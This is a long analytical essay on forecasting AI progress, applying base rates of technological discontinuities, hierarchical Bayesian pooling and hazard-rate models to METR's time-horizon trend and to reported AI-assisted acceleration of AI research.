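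Changes in the rate of progress are more relevant to forecasting AI trends. Grace reports that 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For instance, after a new class of superconductors produced a jump in 1987, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4. Grace calls this count a quick observation that needs checking. The project also looked for sudden progress, so it would have found accelerations more easily than slowdowns.

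The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this kind of selection in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by drawing his own sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. After brief reading on each, he judged that 19 had made a sudden leap, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the leaps big, which gives a base rate of 24% for a big leap at some point in a technology's history.

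Sempere's sample is less selected, but his judgments are more subjective, and he suspects that his interest in leaps made him see too many. AI Impacts also studied eight of his technologies. He had rated seven as plausibly big leaps and the eighth as a possible medium one. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the project had confirmed a jump in the data for only three of the eight.

Sempere's yearly rate leaves out technologies that have not yet made a big leap. Excluding printing, 11 technologies took an average of 88 years to make their first one, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning, whichever was later. This gives about 1% a year. If the other 38 had gone an average of 150 years each without a big leap, the rate for all 49 would be 11/6,669, or 0.16%. Sempere knows that his 1% applies only to technologies that make a leap. For the largest and clearest leaps, he multiplies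 it by the roughly 10% of technologies that he expects to have one, which gives 0.1% a year. AI Impacts also found about 0.1% a year, though some of its series include thousands of years with very little data, which lowers the average.

### Accelerations in computing

Researchers can also test for breaks by checking whether two growth rates fit a series significantly better than one. Computing has the best long record for this. The economist William Nordhaus traced the cost and speed of calculation from hand calculation in the nineteenth century onward and found a major break around the Second World War, after which progress was much faster. In 2011 Béla Nagy and colleagues examined six long series on computing speed, data storage and communication. They could reject a constant exponential rate in all six, but could not reject a curve whose doubling time keeps getting shorter.

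Both results follow a task, computing, across several techniques, from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes to chips. They show that a trend can break upwards, and that a line fitted to a few decades may be part of a steeper curve. They don't show how often this happens elsewhere, because computing is probably the most successful technology of the past century. In their more varied sample, Sood and colleagues found that technologies introduced later improved faster, with a correlation of over 0.6 between calendar time and the logarithm of the growth rate.

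No study discussed here gives a general hazard rate for exponential trends, meaning the chance that one ends in a given year, and there does not seem to be a published one. Research on extrapolation is scarce. Tsai and colleagues searched 5,498 records from 1990 to 2022 and found 25 studies that fitted their review. Estimating the hazard rate would take a few hundred data series, chosen without regard to how they ended, and one definition of a break applied to all of them. The nearest published figure is the 0.1% a year for large jumps, which are a different event from the end of a trend.

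### Do new techniques arrive in time?

The writer Lizka Vaintrob argues that people who expect AI progress to slow often correctly identify a cause of past growth that will run out, but wrongly conclude that the trend will end with it. When one technique reaches its limit, an unexpected one takes over and the thing people cared about keeps improving, so the overall curve is a stack of S-curves. Obstacles are easy to see in advance, but the ways around them may not have been invented yet, so even a careful list of known causes tends to make the future look more constrained than it is. She therefore thinks forecasters should give some weight to the trend simply continuing, even when they can see its current cause running out. She accepts that some growth, such as the spread of a disease, does have a ceiling.

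Critics reply that the next technique won't necessarily arrive just as the last one stops improving. A stack of S-curves has flat stretches, and we can't tell from the argument how long they last.

The histories above contain both short and long gaps. Jets beat the propeller speed record after six years, most of them years of war, but the SR-71's record has stood for fifty years. The temperature record for superconductors stayed at about 23 degrees above absolute zero from 1973 until 1986. David Burg and Jesse Ausubel found in 2021 that the transistor density of Intel's processors had risen in six waves between 1959 and 2013. Each wave raised density at least tenfold in about six years and was followed by at least three years of almost no growth. Moore's law looks smooth because the chart covers half a century. A count of its breaks would give about a dozen if each had to last at least two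 years, but might give none if the minimum were five.

A three-year gap in progress hardly matters for a slow technology, but one that doubles every four months would lose nine doublings, or a factor of 512. So even if Vaintrob is right about AI over several decades, a forecast for 2029 could be far too high.

AI's own history is ambiguous evidence on whether trends stall. Funding and interest collapsed in the "AI winters", usually dated 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000, and critics cite these as periods when progress stalled. But the ratings of chess programs rose steadily through the second winter. These programs ran on ordinary processors, which kept getting faster regardless of what happened in AI research, so the ratings may show only that computer chess had an outside source of progress.

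The dispute also depends on who chooses the measure, and when. After 2004, people who cared about total computing power could say that parallel processors had continued the old trend, while people whose programs could use only one processor at a time saw a real slowdown. The claim that new techniques fill the gap is testable only if forecasters name the measure beforehand. Otherwise, they can wait until a trend breaks and then switch to a broader one that has not.

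### Forecasts of the end

The solar projections that Astral Codex Ten mocked came from the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. If yearly installations had stayed at their 2013 level of about 40 gigawatts, the world would have had about 620 gigawatts of solar capacity by the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the actual figure. The agency's main scenarios assumed that governments would not go beyond existing or announced policies. It did not present them as forecasts, but many readers used them that way.

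A good theory of the process can also give a false limit. Physicists explained superconductivity in 1957, in work that won a Nobel Prize, and Grace notes that they understood the theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a superconductor at around that temperature in a ceramic, a type of material that few people had thought to try and to which the limit did not apply. By 1988 related materials had reached about 125 kelvin.

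Clock speed is the opposite case. In the early 2000s Intel expected the Pentium 4's design to reach about 10 billion steps a second, but it stopped at 3.8 billion. Intel's engineers knew the physics of heat and leakage as well as anyone, and had a strong incentive to forecast correctly.

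## How hierarchical models combine AI's record with other technologies

Even if someone published a hazard rate for technology trends in general, a forecaster would still have to weigh it against AI's own record. AI's seven years of growth should get some weight, but how much depends on how precise AI's data are and how much technologies differ from one another. A *hierarchical model* estimates both. It gives each technology its own parameters, such as a drift and a hazard rate, and assumes that these come from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the technologies together.

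### Partial pooling

Suppose we want to estimate the drift of solar module prices and have data on 53 technologies. With *no pooling*, we use only solar's own price changes. According to *Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling for Tailoring Metric Thresholds* (2018), the statistician Richard McElreath compares this to amnesia, because nothing learned from one case carries over to the next. With *complete pooling*, we assume all 53 technologies have the same drift and use the average, 0.11 a year. That happens to be close for solar (0.10), but far too low for transistors (0.50) and far too high for milk (0.02).

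In their hindcasts, Farmer and Lafond estimated drift and volatility separately for each technology (no pooling) but used one value of θ, the carry-over of shocks from year to year, for all of them (complete pooling).

*Partial pooling* is a compromise in which the data set the weights. Let x be a technology's own estimated drift and s its standard error. Let m be the mean drift across technologies and V the variance of their true drifts. If both the errors and the true drifts follow normal distributions, we should weight each source of information by one over its variance:

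pooled estimate = (x/s² + m/V) / (1/s² + 1/V) = w · x + (1 − w) · m,

where

w = V / (V + s²).

The estimate for a technology gives most of the weight to its own data when its record is precise (small s), and to the group mean when technologies are much alike (small V). No pooling is the limit where V is infinite, and complete pooling is the limit where V is zero. Moving an estimate towards the group mean is called *shrinkage*.

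The mean of the 53 drifts in Farmer and Lafond's table gives m = 0.108. Their standard deviation is 0.154. Some of that spread is estimation error, but removing it lowers the standard deviation by less than 5%, so V is about 0.15², or 0.0225. The standard error of each drift is the technology's volatility divided by the square root of the number of yearly changes. The table gives the results for six technologies, again without minus signs.

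| Technology | Own drift | Standard error | Weight on own data | Pooled drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photovoltaics | 0.10 | 0.03 | 97% | 0.10 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.04 | 94% | 0.47 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.06 | 85% | 0.40 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.07 | 81% | 0.49 |
| Laser diodes | 0.36 | 0.08 | 76% | 0.30 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.24 | 28% | 0.32 |

The estimate for DNA sequencing changes most because its record is short and very erratic. From late 2011 to 2022, the cost of sequencing fell at a drift of about 0.25, so the pooled figure would have been a much better forecast than 0.84. That was partly luck, because the 0.84 average included four years of extraordinary progress and the formula uses no information about when such a period will end.

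Dennis Lindley and Adrian Smith worked out the general Bayesian theory of hierarchical models in 1972. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris made the idea famous in the 1970s with baseball. They took the batting averages of 18 players after 45 times at bat in the 1970 season, shrank them towards the group average, and used the results to predict the rest of the season. The total squared error was less than a third of the error from using the players' own averages. But shrinkage did not help Roberto Clemente, one of the best hitters of his time. He had started the season at .400, and shrinkage lowered his estimate to about .290. He hit .346 over the rest of the season, so the pooled estimate was about as far off as the original.

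Partial pooling usually improves the average forecast but makes some individual forecasts worse. *Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (2024) compared the three methods on seven tools, some of which had little data. The total squared error was 0.234 with no pooling, 0.187 with complete pooling and 0.176 with partial pooling, although complete pooling was slightly better for at least two of the tools. The textbook *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) notes that partial pooling fits each group's past data less well than a separate model does but predicts new data more reliably.

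Pooling sometimes barely changes the estimates. *Bayesian hierarchical analysis of a multifaceted program against extreme poverty* (2021) applied a hierarchical model to the sites of an anti-poverty programme and found that the group average received only 2 to 7% of the weight in each site's estimate, because the sites' own estimates were precise compared with the differences between sites.

### AI's rate of progress

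METR's long-run trend is an example of a case far from the rest of the group. Its doubling time of 207 days corresponds to a drift of 1.22 a year, which is higher than the drift of any of the 53 technologies.

We also need a standard error for the slope. METR's usual margin of error, a factor of about two in each direction, corresponds to a standard error of 0.35 in the natural logarithm. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* covered only 12 frontier models. If their errors were independent and their release dates evenly spread over six years, the slope would have a standard error of about 0.06. Errors that all the models share would shift the whole line without changing its slope. We use 0.1 in this example to leave some room for other problems.

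The weight on AI's own data is then 0.0225/(0.0225 + 0.01), or 69%, and the pooled drift is

0.69 × 1.22 + 0.31 × 0.11 = 0.88.

That is a doubling time of 288 days. Time horizons would grow 2.4-fold a year instead of 3.4-fold, because solar panels, polystyrene and milk have improved more slowly than AI.

The result is stranger with more recent data, because evidence that AI has been progressing faster would lead us to forecast slower progress. METR's fit since 2023 has a doubling time of 129 days (interval 104 to 158), which is a drift of 1.96 with a standard error of 0.21. The larger standard error reduces the weight on AI's own data to a third, and the pooled drift falls to 0.73, a doubling time of 348 days.

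The formula is correct, but the normal distribution is a bad description of how drifts vary. It implies that an observed drift of 1.22 is more than six standard deviations from the mean, which should happen less than once in a billion cases. We should therefore doubt the distribution before we doubt the observation.

A normal distribution fits the drifts of the 53 technologies poorly. The slowest 48 have a mean drift of 0.06 and a standard deviation of only 0.03, while the other five range from 0.36 to 0.84. A normal distribution with a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.15 is too wide for the slowest 48 and too narrow for the other five. It also implies that costs are rising for nearly a quarter of technologies, although Farmer and Lafond kept only those with falling costs.

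Assuming that the logarithm of the drift is normally distributed helps a great deal. AI is still unusual, at 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, but the pooled drift is now 1.19, very close to AI's own estimate. This version can only describe technologies that are improving, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm.

### Heavy-tailed priors

Another solution is a prior with *heavy tails*, which makes extreme cases rare but not practically impossible. The usual choice is a Student t distribution. Let d be the distance between a technology's own estimate and the group mean. With a normal prior, shrinkage moves the estimate by

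d · s² / (V + s²),

which increases in proportion to the distance. With a Student t prior, the shift is approximately

s² · (ν + 1) · d / (νc² + d²)

when s is small. Here c is the scale of the distribution and ν its *degrees of freedom*. Lower values of ν mean heavier tails. For distant cases the d² in the denominator dominates, so the shift gets smaller as the distance grows.

Under a Student t prior with ν = 3 and c = 0.15, AI's estimated drift falls from 1.22 to about 1.18, compared with 0.88 under the normal prior. For an ordinary technology, the two priors give nearly the same answer. An estimate of 0.26, also with a standard error of 0.1, falls to 0.21 under the normal prior and 0.22 under the Student t.

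| Prior for the drift | Pooled drift for AI | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (AI's own data) | 1.22 | 207 days |
| Normal | 0.88 | 288 days |
| Normal on a logarithmic scale | 1.19 | 213 days |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.18 | 214 days |

Shrinkage normally keeps a forecaster from taking a fluke too seriously. A heavy-tailed prior removes that protection in the most extreme cases, so it is a good choice only if extreme estimates are more likely to be real than mistaken. This seems true of METR's trend, because the horizons grew from seconds to hours, and even a tenfold error at one end would change the average drift over six years by less than 0.4.

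The other technologies then have almost no influence on the estimate of AI's current rate. That is fine, because AI's own data measure the rate fairly well. Those data contain far less information about how long the trend will last.

### How long the trend will last

To pool information about persistence, we need a distribution of hazard rates across technologies. The *gamma distribution* is convenient. Its density is proportional to

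λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ),

where λ is the hazard rate, a is the *shape* and b is the *rate* of the distribution. Its mean is a/b.

Multiplying the density by e^(−λT), the probability of T years without a break, gives λ^(a−1) · e^(−(b+T)λ), which is another gamma distribution with b replaced by b + T. Averaging e^(−λt) over the new distribution gives the chance that the trend will last another t years:

P(lasts t more years after T) = ((b + T) / (b + T + t))^a.

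Each break in the record would raise a by one. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives Sevilla and Erdil's age-only formula, T/(T + t).

Suppose, for illustration, that hazard rates average 10% a year across technologies, with a = 2 and b = 20. For a trend that has lasted seven years, the chance of surviving another two is (27/29)², or 87%, so the chance that it ends in that time is 13%. The age-only rule gives a 22% chance of ending, and a hazard rate fixed at 10% gives 18%.

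| Assumption about the hazard rate | Chance of a break within 2 years | Chance of a break within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Age-only rule | 22% | 42% |
| Fixed at 10% a year | 18% | 39% |
| Gamma, mean 20% (a = 2, b = 10) | 20% | 40% |
| Gamma, mean 10% (a = 2, b = 20) | 13% | 29% |
| Gamma, mean 5% (a = 2, b = 40) | 8% | 18% |

The gamma prior with a mean of 10% gives a lower figure than the fixed hazard because hazard rates differ between technologies. Fragile trends tend to break early, so a trend that has lasted seven years is more likely to be durable. Its expected hazard rate falls from 10% to 2/27, or 7.4%.

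The size of this effect depends on how much hazard rates vary, which the shape parameter a controls, much as V does for the drift. The standard deviation of the hazard rate is its mean divided by √a. With a = 0.5 and b = 5, the mean is still 10%, but technologies differ much more, and the chance of a break within two years is only 7%. As a grows with the mean fixed, the hazard rates of all technologies approach the same value and the chance approaches 18%. A forecaster who knows the average hazard rate but not the variation therefore still has a wide range of possible answers.

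A count of breaks from other technologies is easy to misuse. The five illustrative series in the previous section had three breaks in 186 years. Setting a = 3 and b = 186 would give AI a 3% chance of a break within two years. But that treats all the years as if they came from AI, which is complete pooling. It allows for uncertainty about the average hazard rate, but not for the possibility that AI's rate is unusual. Estimating how much hazard rates vary between technologies requires data on many technologies, some of them with several breaks, to see whether breaks are concentrated in a few fragile trends.

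AI's own data cannot replace that information, because even a hazard rate of 43% a year would leave a 5% chance of seven years without a break. By contrast, METR's data give an estimate of 1.22 for the long-run drift, accurate to within perhaps 20%. The prior therefore matters much more for the hazard rate than for the drift.

The result also depends on whether the faster growth since 2024 counts as a break. Counting it as one raises a from 2 to 3 and the chance of another break within two years from 13% to 19%. Under the age-only rule, that chance rises from 22% to 40%, because that rule uses no other evidence to offset a single event.

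### Mixture priors from clinical trials

Medical statisticians often have to decide how much to borrow from earlier studies. Suppose a company is testing a new drug, and several earlier trials have recorded how patients on a placebo fared. The company can use those results to give the placebo to fewer people. But patients in the new trial may be sicker or receive better routine care, which would make the earlier results misleading.

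In 2014, Heinz Schmidli and colleagues proposed a solution called a *robust mixture prior*. It combines a prior based on the earlier trials with a vague prior that allows almost any result. The two priors are given starting weights, for example 90% and 10%. If the new placebo group resembles the earlier ones, most of the weight stays on the prior from the earlier trials. If it is very different, the weight moves to the vague prior, and the new trial's results depend mainly on its own data.

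By Bayes' rule, the new weight of each part of the prior is proportional to its old weight times the probability it gave to the observed data. For AI's drift, we could put 95% of the weight on the normal prior from the 53 technologies and 5% on a much wider one with a standard deviation of 1. The observed drift of 1.22 is more than ten million times as probable under the wide prior, so the wide prior's weight rises from 5% to over 99.999%. The normal prior then has almost no effect on the pooled drift, which is 1.21.

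A mixture helps much less with the hazard rate. Suppose AI's hazard rate is equally likely to come from the gamma distribution with a mean of 10% or from that of a far more durable class, with a mean of 2% (a = 2, b = 100). Seven unbroken years had a probability of 55% under the 10% prior and 87% under the 2% prior, so observing them raises the probability of the durable class only from 50% to 61%.

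The two priors imply a 13% and a 4% chance of a break within two years, and the mixture gives 7%. Seven years of data are not enough to determine which prior is right. In a clinical trial, even a small placebo group can reveal that the earlier studies were a poor match, but an AI trend that has not broken provides no comparable test of its hazard rate. The mixture's estimate therefore depends largely on the starting weights given to the two priors.

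### Nested groups

A hierarchical model can include natural groups of technologies. AI might belong to a group of information technologies, which in turn belongs to the set of all technologies. The model then shrinks its estimate of each trend towards the group's average, and each group's average towards the overall average. *A Bayesian Programming Approach to Car-following Model Calibration and Validation* (2023), which pools data on drivers, explains that such a model can have any number of levels.

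With these data, using a better-matched group does not solve the problem with AI's drift. Farmer and Lafond classify transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes as hardware. Their drifts average 0.47, which is much closer to AI's than the overall mean of 0.11. But they also differ less from one another, with a standard deviation of 0.09, so if AI belonged to this group, its own data would receive only 46% of the weight. The pooled drift would then be 0.82, even lower than the 0.88 from all 53 technologies.

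Four technologies are too few to estimate the spread within a group precisely. A 95% confidence interval for the hardware group's standard deviation runs from 0.05 to 0.34. The pooled doubling time for AI is about 400 days at the lower end and about 218 days at the upper end. A full Bayesian model averages over the possible standard deviations. Averaging normal distributions with different variances produces heavier tails, and for one common choice of prior on the variance the result is exactly a Student t distribution. A heavy-tailed prior therefore partly reflects uncertainty about how much technologies vary.

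### Covariates

A *covariate* is a measured characteristic that helps predict a parameter. Trends whose inputs are growing may be less likely to break, for example, so the model could let the hazard rate depend on input growth g:

ln λ = k₀ − k₁ · g,

where k₀ and k₁ are the same for all technologies. AI's prior would then come mainly from technologies with similar input growth, rather than from the average technology.

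Government support is another candidate covariate. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses* examined how the costs of eight energy-related technologies fell as production grew. For five of them, each doubling of production began to reduce costs by a larger percentage than before. Across several of the technologies, larger reductions per doubling were strongly correlated with public investment or programmes to promote adoption. Government support may not have caused the change, since governments may choose to support technologies that are about to take off. Eight technologies are also too few to estimate the effects of several covariates at once.

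A covariate is less reliable when the case we care about is outside the range of the data. Extending Farmer and Lafond's line for volatility against drift to AI's drift of 1.22 gives a volatility of about 0.95. With six years of data, the standard error of AI's drift would then be nearly 0.4 rather than 0.1. Under the normal prior, the pooled drift would fall to 0.25, a doubling time of almost three years. But the fastest technology in their data has a drift of 0.84, so this estimate depends on the line staying straight beyond that point.

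### The drift after a break

Forecasting also requires a distribution for the drift after a break. The simplest change-point models estimate one rate before the break and another after it. *Change point models*, from the documentation for the statistical programming language Stan, fits one to British coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962. The model gives each rate its own prior, starts by treating every year as equally likely to be the break, and estimates that the change came around 1891. It describes a past break well but does not allow for new ones.

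van den Hauwe, Paap and van Dijk (2011), in *An Alternative Bayesian Approach to Structural Breaks in Time Series Models*, included future breaks. In each period there is a probability π of a break. If one occurs, the new parameter comes from a common distribution, which they call the *baseline prior*. Otherwise the old value continues. After h periods, the distribution of the parameter is

(1 − π)^h · current distribution + [1 − (1 − π)^h] · baseline prior.

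With a break probability of 10% a year, the current drift has a 59% chance of lasting five years and a 35% chance of lasting ten. Longer-range forecasts therefore depend more on the baseline prior.

If we used the 53 technologies as the baseline for AI, the typical drift after a break would be about 0.1. Time horizons that had doubled every few months would then take around seven years to double. This assumption is very pessimistic, and the 53 drifts don't support it, because they show how fast technologies usually improve but not what happens to an unusually fast one when its pace changes.

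Van den Hauwe and colleagues discuss an alternative that starts from the old value and adds a random change. For technologies, multiplying the old drift by a random factor would make more sense, since a change of 0.3 is small for AI but enormous for milk. The histories in the previous section give some idea of the possible factors. The drift in clock speed fell to about 9% of its earlier value after 2004, and the drift in the airspeed record fell to almost zero after 1965. The drift in DNA sequencing costs quadrupled in 2007, then fell in 2011 to about 15% of that higher value. These examples were chosen because they are striking, so the typical break is probably milder.

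Van den Hauwe and colleagues also let the model learn the baseline prior from past breaks. They warn that a single series usually has few breaks, so the data may change the prior very little. Combining many technologies would help, because each break in any of them adds information about what happens next. They also suggest that the probability of a break could depend on covariates.

### Models fitted so far

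*Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, divides hierarchical models into a data layer, a process layer and a parameter layer. A complete model for this problem would describe METR's measurement errors in the data layer, the drift and its breaks in the process layer, and how drifts and hazard rates vary across technologies in the parameter layer. Researchers have fitted parts of such a model, but no published model seems to combine AI's trend with those of other technologies.

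Most hierarchical models of AI pool data across tasks. Nguyen and Fithian gave each of METR's 228 tasks its own difficulty, which depends on how long the task takes humans, which of 79 families it belongs to, and a task-specific random effect. They also accounted for dependence between repeated runs. In 83% of system–task pairs, the AI system either succeeded on every run or failed on every run, compared with the roughly 60% that independent runs would produce. Their model predicted the results of task families left out of the fit better than the METR method they used as a baseline, on all 12 measures they tried, but it does not include a trend.

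Moss did include a trend in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. With an exponential trend, the doubling time was 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). When tasks of the same length were allowed to differ in difficulty, the 80% time horizon for a randomly chosen task was about a tenth of that for a task of average difficulty, because hard tasks reduce the success rate more than easy ones raise it. Using the lower horizon changed the forecast dates by less than two years, since it lowered the whole trend line without changing its slope. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's own. In March 2026, METR said that it had not explored Bayesian models thoroughly enough to present results.

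Korenblit, commenting on Moss's analysis, added a single trend break, which the model placed in early 2024, with a slope more than seven times as steep afterwards. When he weighted the models by how well they predicted, the one with a break received 64% of the weight, but he called this "a lean, not a clear win" over a straight line. He also found that a Student t distribution fitted the variation in human completion times much better than a lognormal, so heavy-tailed distributions are useful within METR's data as well.

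Farmer and Lafond, as well as Nagy and colleagues, modelled forecast errors across technologies, but neither team estimated how hazard rates vary between technologies, which is the quantity most needed in the calculations for AI.

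## What the pooled evidence implies for AI forecasts

Farmer and Lafond's error formula can give a range for future time horizons without a hazard rate, because the hindcast errors it is based on already include the effects of trend breaks. The formula needs only a trend's drift, its volatility and the length of its record. METR's time horizon has a long-run drift of 1.22 a year, estimated from about six years of data, but its volatility is much less certain.

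### The likely range after two years

At a drift of 1.22, the time horizon grows by a factor of e^(2 × 1.22), or about 11, in two years. The full version of the formula, which includes the carry-over of shocks from one year to the next, gives an expected squared error of

K² · [(1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m) · (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²).

For a record of m = 6 yearly changes, a forecast τ = 2 years ahead and a carry-over of θ = 0.63, the forecast error has a variance of 3.77K², where K is the volatility. Its standard deviation is therefore 1.94K in natural-log units.

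Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line and a power law to the relation between volatility (K) and drift. At AI's speed, the straight line gives K = 0.95, while the power law, K = 0.51 · (drift)^0.72, gives 0.58. Both figures are extrapolations well beyond DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53 technologies, and neither curve is very accurate even there. DNA sequencing had a volatility of 0.83, but the straight line gives 0.66 and the power law gives 0.45. Both curves overestimate the volatility of transistors.

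METR's series provides a rough check. *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's original estimates, lists horizons of 2.4 seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019, 8.9 seconds for a version of GPT-3 in May 2020, 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023. METR's original figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was 56 minutes. The natural logarithm of the horizon grew by 1.0, 0.8, 2.2 and 1.2 per year over these four intervals, which implies a volatility of about 0.67. Four intervals are too few for a good estimate (the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 2.5), and some of the variation is measurement error.

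| Source of the volatility | Volatility | Growth in two years, within one standard deviation | Chance of no growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.58 | 4-fold to 36-fold | 4% |
| METR's own series | 0.67 | 3-fold to 42-fold | 6% |
| Straight line | 0.95 | 2-fold to 73-fold | 12% |

The last column uses a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, to allow for uncertainty about the volatility. A normal distribution would give 2% for the power law and 9% for the straight line. The chances under both distributions are probably somewhat too high, because the formula describes costs, which can rise as well as fall, while the longest time horizon achieved so far can't get shorter.

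From a starting point of 16 hours, the median forecast after two years is about 180 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work. The widest range in the table runs from 29 hours, less than a working week, to about 1,160 hours, or seven months. The track records of other technologies offer little help in judging which end of that range is more likely.

The range also depends on the long-run trend being the right one to extend. Using METR's drift since 2023, which is 1.96 a year, raises the median forecast from 11-fold to 50-fold growth. That is above the top of the range in the first two rows of the table, so the choice of starting date matters about as much as the random variation the formula allows for.

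### A hindcast from February 2025

We can test the formula on a year that has already passed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a time horizon of 60 minutes on METR's later set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was released just under a year later. Extending the long-run trend to that date gives 3.2 hours, but METR measured about 12 hours.

The forecast was too low by a factor of 3.8, or 1.33 in the natural logarithm. With the power-law volatility, the formula's standard deviation for a forecast one year ahead is 0.63, so the miss was 2.1 standard deviations. Under the formula, an upward miss at least that large has a probability of about 4%. With the straight-line volatility, the standard deviation is 1.01, the miss was 1.3 standard deviations, and the probability is about 12%. The long-run trend did poorly here, but not badly enough to reject the formula.

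Moving AI's drift towards the average of the other technologies would have made the forecast worse. The pooled drift of 0.88, which comes from the normal prior in the previous section, gives a forecast of only 2.3 hours.

Some of the miss may come from the measurements. METR revised its method between the two readings, and the 60-minute figure predates the correction of March 2026. Aigazine reported METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. If the horizon had been 6 hours, the miss would have been only 1.0 or 0.6 standard deviations. The correction probably matters less, since METR found that it lowered recent horizons by at most 20%. The change of tasks matters even less for this comparison. According to METR, it raised the horizon by 7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, and left the long-run doubling time at 196 days.

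Other forecasts from the same period were also too low. In early 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast the longest time horizon any AI system would have at the end of the year. As she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Soon afterwards METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, half her year-end median, and by May it estimated another system's at 16 hours or more.

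Cotra's range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 in the logarithm, while the formula gives between 0.7 and 1.1 for the same period of just over a year. A forecaster who had used the 53 technologies to estimate uncertainty would have kept her median but widened her range, which seems a sensible correction given what happened next.

The largest miss concerned a different time horizon, for tasks that AI systems complete without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, one team predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The same team's *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* later put OpenAI's new model at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly everything in the test.

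These three failures of extrapolation aren't independent, since they all cover roughly the same burst of progress, and people are more likely to write about a forecast that went badly wrong. But they show that extending a trend in AI can underestimate progress as well as overestimate it. Farmer and Lafond found that costs fell slightly less than forecast over long periods, which would suggest lowering the median forecast, while AI's recent record suggests raising it.

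### Money, computing power and other inputs

AI's inputs cannot keep growing at recent rates for long. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $100 million in 2023 to about $30 billion in the spring of 2026, a 300-fold increase in three years. At that rate, its revenue would exceed the output of the world economy in a little over four years. Investors can pay for data centres ahead of revenue for a while, but their money is also limited.

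Use of AI inside the companies has grown even faster. OpenAI valued its median researcher's daily use of coding agents in October 2026 at $2,400, based on the prices it charges customers. That was 62% more than in September. A year of growth at that monthly rate would bring the figure to nearly $800,000 per researcher per day, so some of this growth must stop soon, whatever happens to the technology.

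Some of the fast progress since 2024 may also come from a source that will run out. Developers moved a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. They could raise this share very quickly while it was small, but once it is large, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. The philosopher Toby Ord and others expect progress to slow for reasons like this.

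Slower growth in inputs lowers the drift, usually gradually. If growth in computing power accounted for half the long-run drift, and that growth stopped, the drift would fall from 1.22 to 0.61. Time horizons would then double every 14 months instead of seven. The one-half share is an assumption, because computing power also goes into the experiments that produce better algorithms, and researchers have not separated the two effects well.

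The record of other technologies can't show when growth in AI's inputs will slow. METR looked for approaching limits during its eleven weeks at Anthropic and found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data for the next twelve months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR added that it was not confident in this conclusion and that its view of these obstacles had changed several times during the study.

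### AI systems that speed up AI research

The strongest reason to expect faster progress is that AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this.

The estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and thinks other causes were probably more important in late 2025.

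If time horizons sped up by the same factors and stayed at the new pace, the two-year forecast would change enormously:

| Pace compared with the long-run trend | Doubling time | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 207 days | 11-fold |
| 1.1 | 189 days | 15-fold |
| 1.4 | 148 days | 30-fold |
| 1.9 | 109 days | 103-fold |
| 2.9 | 72 days | about 1,200-fold |

Growth of 103-fold is 1.9 standard deviations above the median with the power-law volatility and 1.2 with the straight-line volatility. A forecaster who knew only the record of other technologies would therefore give growth at least that fast a probability of 6 to 14%. METR's evidence from inside Anthropic should raise that probability.

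The size of the acceleration is hard to estimate. The table multiplies the long-run trend, but time horizons were already growing faster than that during METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, and multiplying the faster trend would give more growth. But Infobae reports METR's warning that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period, which would exaggerate the acceleration. The benchmarks also consist mainly of tasks with answers that are easy to check.

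Readers can't check most of this for themselves. Anthropic used its right to remove confidential material, and METR says this included a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals, saying the details would help others go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may well be a good reason, but outsiders still have to rely on METR's judgment.

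Anthropic's employees gave a much larger figure than 1.9. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, a twelvefold gain on part of the work would not speed up the whole company twelvefold. If AI sped up half the work by a factor of 12 and left the rest unchanged, the total time would fall to

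0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54

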